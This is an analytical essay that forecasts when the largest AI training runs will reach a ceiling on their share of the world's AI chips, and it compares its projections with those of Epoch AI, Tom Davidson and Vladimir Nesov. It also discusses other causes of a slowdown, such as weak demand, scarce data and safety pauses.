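At the ceiling, the run would occupy about 45 million H100e. If computing per watt keeps growing 1.4× a year, they would need roughly 13 GW. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that single campuses of 1–5 GW will likely be possible by 2030, and that a network of campuses in different regions could draw 2–45 GW. It estimates that a single campus could support a run of up to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP and a network up to 2 × 10³⁰. The run therefore appears physically possible, but the developer would have to spread it over several sites.

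The 30% world share is also roughly consistent with OpenAI's plans. According to Epoch AI, the company forecasts internally that it will have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, then with the same efficiency gains, OpenAI would have about 21 million H100e at the end of 2027, or 16% of the projected stock. At that pace, its share would reach 30% around the end of 2029.

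### The ceiling matters less than the gap

Other growth rates give very different dates for the same ceiling. At 5× a year for training and 3× for the stock, the share takes 5.5 years to reach it. At 4× and 3×, it takes almost ten. Other ceilings give the following times, in years from mid-2025:

| Ceiling on the annual share | 5× against 2.5× | 5× against 3× | 4× against 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (20% × 20% × 3 months) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
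| 2.3% (30% × 30% × 3 months) | 2.5 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| 6.8% (30% × 30% × 9 months) | 4.1 | 5.5 | 9.8 |
| 10% (30% of all chips for 4 months) | 4.6 | 6.3 | 11.2 |
| 20% (40% × 50% × 1 year) | 5.6 | 7.7 | 13.6 |

Raising the ceiling from 6.8% to 20% adds only 1.6 years in the first column. Lowering training growth from 5× to 4× and raising stock growth from 2.5× to 3× adds 5.7 years. Gaining that much time by raising the ceiling alone would require a ceiling of about 360%, which is impossible.

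The limit could arrive between late 2026 and 2028 if the ceiling is very low, with competition keeping training runs at three months and no developer getting more than a fifth of the world's chips.

The highest ceiling in the table is probably unrealistic, because other models need training too. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that a year's training runs together use about five times as much compute as the largest one. If that ratio holds and the largest run uses 6.8% of the world's computing for the year, all final runs together use 34%. If the largest run used 20%, they would use all of it and leave nothing for experiments or users. Developers could reach 20% only if they concentrated training in far fewer runs.

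### Starting again from GPT-6 Astra

The scenario requires a training run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in mid-2026, nearly four times the middle estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's annual share was about 0.3% of the chips sold by the end of 2025, or 0.16% of the larger number probably sold by its release.

The training compute of the largest known run therefore grew only about 1.3× a year from Grok 4 to Astra. The highest 16-bit estimate for Astra gives 2.6× a year, which is still no faster than the stock of AI chips grew. Unless OpenAI trained Astra in 8-bit arithmetic or another developer did a larger run in secret, the compute of the largest run has grown at the same rate as the stock or more slowly since mid-2025, while the run's share of the stock was still far below any plausible ceiling.

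What this does to the date depends on what happens next. If the share starts at 0.2% in September 2026 and then grows at the old rates, it reaches 6.8% later than in the first scenario:

| Growth of training and stock | Starting from Grok 4 | Starting from Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 5× against 2.5× | 2029 | 2031 |
| 5× against 3× | 2030–31 | 2033 |
| 4× against 3× | 2035 | 2038 |

If a developer instead catches up with one very large training run, the dates calculated from Grok 4 still apply. OpenAI's planned 400,000 additional chips might allow it to catch up partway.

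### What other forecasters expect

Tom Davidson made an early version of this calculation in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He wanted to know how quickly AI might go from automating a fifth of intellectual work to automating all of it. His model calculates spending on the largest run by multiplying the world's spending on computing by the fraction that goes to that run. That fraction can't grow indefinitely, and Davidson thought a run could realistically use at most about 10% of the FLOP the world could perform in a year, for example 30% of all computing for four months. He called even that "somewhat aggressive".

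Davidson writes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that the rise in the fraction of the world's computing used for the largest training run "can only go on for so long". As of July 2022, the largest public run, Google's PaLM, had used about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. He put the maximum at 2 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁸, so the fraction could still grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold. He expected spending on the largest run to rise 400-fold by 2030 while the world's total computing rose only fivefold, which would leave room for the fraction to grow another 10- to 100-fold. After that, runs in his model grow only as fast as the world's computing until investors "wake up" to what AI could earn and put a larger fraction into training, until it reaches the maximum.

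Davidson's totals included ordinary graphics chips and, at the upper end, the processors in phones and computers. If we count only NVIDIA's AI chips, PaLM's training run could have grown roughly 300-fold before reaching 10% of the total. By the same measure, Grok 4's training run could have grown 25-fold in 2025. So, at least for AI chips, training runs had only as much room to grow in 2025 as Davidson expected them to have in 2030.

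Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy also gives growth rates for the largest run, but it measures "effective compute", which includes improvements in algorithms. Without any help from AI itself, the largest run grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (5×) a year at first, and by 0.4 (2.5×) once the fraction stops rising. These rates match the ones used here for training compute and the chip stock only by coincidence.

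Vladimir Nesov reaches a similar date by looking at spending instead of chip supply. In *Slowdown After 2028*, he estimates that the cost of the computing system for a frontier run grows 2.35× a year. At that rate, a system that costs $22–28 billion in 2026 would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure barely plausible and the 2030 figure out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Once spending stops rising, training compute grows only as fast as computing gets cheaper, which is 1.4× a year instead of 3.55×. In his projection, training compute grows about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and would then take another 22 years to grow by the same factor.

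Investment has risen since Nesov wrote, so $140 billion would now be easier to fund. That is about an eighth of what analysts expect the largest cloud companies to spend in 2028. The 2030 system would still take around two thirds of their expected spending that year. Nesov was too optimistic about the near term, since he thought OpenAI's Texas site could train a model of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, six times the middle estimate for Astra.

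A commenter on the post rebuilt the forecast from the supply of chips. The commenter estimated that training runs would grow about 3.4× a year for the next three years, the product of 1.35× from better chips, 1.65× from more chips and 1.5× from using a larger share of them in one run. Once that share stops growing and progress in the other two slows, the total falls to 1.56× a year. Nesov replied that his own estimate would change little even if chipmakers gave up their profits. Lower prices would cut at most 2.8 years from the 22, because a profit margin can be removed only once.

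Epoch AI's forecasts can look inconsistent because some concern a single factor in training growth and others concern the total. Its dates for the limits on run length and on the fraction of a developer's chips used in one run each concern a single factor, as does its May 2026 statement that the leading developers could use up the room to increase their world share in "just a few years". When one factor reaches its limit, the others can keep growth going for longer. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* covers the total and argues that growth can continue until 2030, when the largest models would use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest models did when the report was published.

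In the median scenario of its 2025 projection of model numbers, Epoch AI extends growth of 4.6× a year to 2030, when the largest training cluster costs $200 billion. All training runs together would then need about 50 GW, half of the roughly 100 GW that AI data centres were expected to draw worldwide. If the largest run accounts for a fifth of all training, its annual share of the worldwide total is 10%, the same as Davidson's maximum. Epoch AI had first assumed a $300 billion cluster but lowered the figure because the cluster would have needed too much power. After 2030, investment in the largest run grows only 1.2× a year in this scenario. With computing per dollar improving 1.3× a year, training compute would grow about 1.6× a year if run lengths stayed the same.

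| Forecast | What runs out | When | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov | Money | After 2028 | 1.4× |
| Commenter on Nesov's post | Share of chips, then factory capacity | Around the same time | About 1.6× |
| Epoch AI, median scenario | Power and chips | 2030 | About 1.6× |
| Davidson | Fraction of world computing | Around 2030, then again at the ceiling | As fast as world computing |
| Scenario above, 5× against 2.5× | Annual share | 2029–2031 | 2.5× |

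The estimates give similar dates, but they aren't independent. All of them extend similar growth rates for training, and several use Epoch AI's data. They differ more on growth afterwards, because Nesov and Epoch AI expect investment to slow as well, which would slow the growth of the chip stock.

### Growth would probably fall in steps

Reaching the limit does not stop training compute from growing, and Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029. The growth rate would fall towards that of the stock, and it could do so in stages as each factor reached its limit:

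| What is still growing | Growth of the largest run |
|---|---|
| Stock 2.5×, world share 1.4×, run length 1.4× | 4.9× |
| Stock 2.5×, world share 1.4× | 3.5× |
| Stock 2.5× | 2.5× |
| Stock, after investment slows | 1.4–1.6× |

The stages could overlap or come in a different order. Run length may already have stopped growing, and growth in the chip stock could slow before growth in the world share does.

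The ceiling is also less sharp than the calculation assumes. A developer does not suddenly lose the ability to take more chips at 6.8%. Each additional chip costs more or displaces more valuable work. One way to represent this is to let the share's growth weaken in proportion to the headroom already used, which turns the exponential curve into an S-shaped one. With the same start, ceiling and initial gap of about 2, the two versions compare like this:

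| Middle of the year | Sharp limit: share | Sharp limit: training growth | Gradual limit: share | Gradual limit: training growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.4% | 5× | 0.4% | 4.8× |
| 2027 | 1.6% | 5× | 1.4% | 4.4× |
| 2029 | 6.4% | 5× | 3.4% | 3.5× |
| 2031 | 6.8% | 2.5× | 5.4% | 2.9× |
| 2033 | 6.8% | 2.5× | 6.4% | 2.6× |

In the gradual version, half of the slowdown has happened by the time the sharp limit would begin, and no single year stands out.

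Outsiders would notice either slowdown late. If growth dropped suddenly from 5× to 2.5× a year, the largest run would fall behind the old trend by a factor of two each year, and the shortfall would take about a year and a half to exceed the threefold error of a typical estimate. If growth slowed gradually, the shortfall would reach a factor of three only around 2030. Effects on the models' abilities might appear even later. Another commenter on Nesov's post expected that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use much larger runs.

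A final rush to buy chips would make the slowdown more abrupt. Davidson imagined one company buying most of NVIDIA's or TSMC's output for a year and making the largest run 100 times bigger. Starting from Grok 4's share, a run that size would take 40% of the world's annual capacity, well above Davidson's own maximum. A single 17-fold jump would reach that maximum, and later runs could then grow only as fast as the world's stock of AI chips.

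### Slowdowns with other causes

Training growth can also slow when developers could still get many more chips. Epoch AI lists changes in investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons for a break in the trend, along with shortages of chips or energy and new ways of developing AI.

Poor returns are the simplest alternative. Epoch AI's 2025 projection includes a conservative scenario in which AI progress disappoints. Companies finish the clusters they are already building, but investment in the largest one levels off at $30 billion, less than a sixth of the median figure for 2030. Nesov estimates that the Texas site alone costs nearly $30 billion. Rapid growth in training compute would then end within a few years because nobody would want larger runs.

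Data could run short too. Nesov cites experiments in which "mixture of experts" models needed several times as much text per active parameter as ordinary models. He estimates that a model with 1 in 32 of its parameters active would do best with about 240 tokens per active parameter. Since training compute is 6 × active parameters × tokens, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 1.7 trillion active parameters and 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets developers had disclosed at the time contained about 40 trillion tokens. A study Nesov cites found that repeating text about five times works nearly as well as using new text, and that up to 15 repetitions still help somewhat.

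The amount of text a training run needs grows with the square root of its compute, so it rises more slowly than the number of chips. Even so, the 3.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP run at the ceiling would need about 3,800 trillion tokens, and a dataset of 100 trillion tokens would have to be repeated 38 times. Data might therefore limit pre-training before chips do. Epoch AI, however, expects chips and power to be tighter constraints through 2030, partly because developers can train on text written by AI. Developers can also use the extra compute for video or reinforcement learning, which need no new text from the internet.

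A third possibility is that developers pause training over safety concerns, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did with some of their training in 2026. A pause lowers training compute for a time while factories keep making chips, so it delays the chip limit. If all frontier developers stopped for three months and then resumed 5× growth without making up the lost time, their later runs would be a third smaller than on the old trend. The chip stock would grow by a quarter during the pause, and the largest run would reach its ceiling about seven months later than without the pause. If only one company paused, a competitor could do the largest run instead, and the trend might not change.

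### Telling the causes apart

The size of the largest run cannot identify the cause of a slowdown by itself, since every cause makes it smaller than expected. Its annual share, the price of renting chips and the use of new chips are more informative together:

| Cause | Annual share of the largest run | Rental price of chips | Where new chips go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip limit | Several percent and steady | High | To training and other uses in stable proportions |
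| Weak demand for AI | Steady or falling | Falling | Buyers cancel or delay orders |
| Poor returns from larger runs only | Falling | Can stay high | To users and experiments |
| Scarce data | Falling | Can stay high | To reinforcement learning, video or users |
| Safety pause | Drops after an announcement, then may recover | Little changed | To work the pause allows |

Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether poor returns or scarce data had slowed the growth of training runs. But a developer that runs out of text should be willing to pay more for data and repeat it more often, while one that gains little from larger runs has no reason to do either. If scarce data were the only problem, runs with a large amount of reinforcement learning could also keep growing.

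Evidence from 2026 suggests that demand for AI computing was strong. Epoch AI reported that rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% that year by May, and that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Yet the largest known training run used only 0.2–0.3% of the world's yearly computing. That is too little for the ceiling to explain the run's size, but scarce chips still might. If customers will pay several dollars for each dollar of computing, a developer has reason to use its chips to serve them and keep its training run small, even when it could get many more chips. If this is the main cause, cheaper chips should lead to larger runs, whereas runs held back by data or poor returns would stay small.
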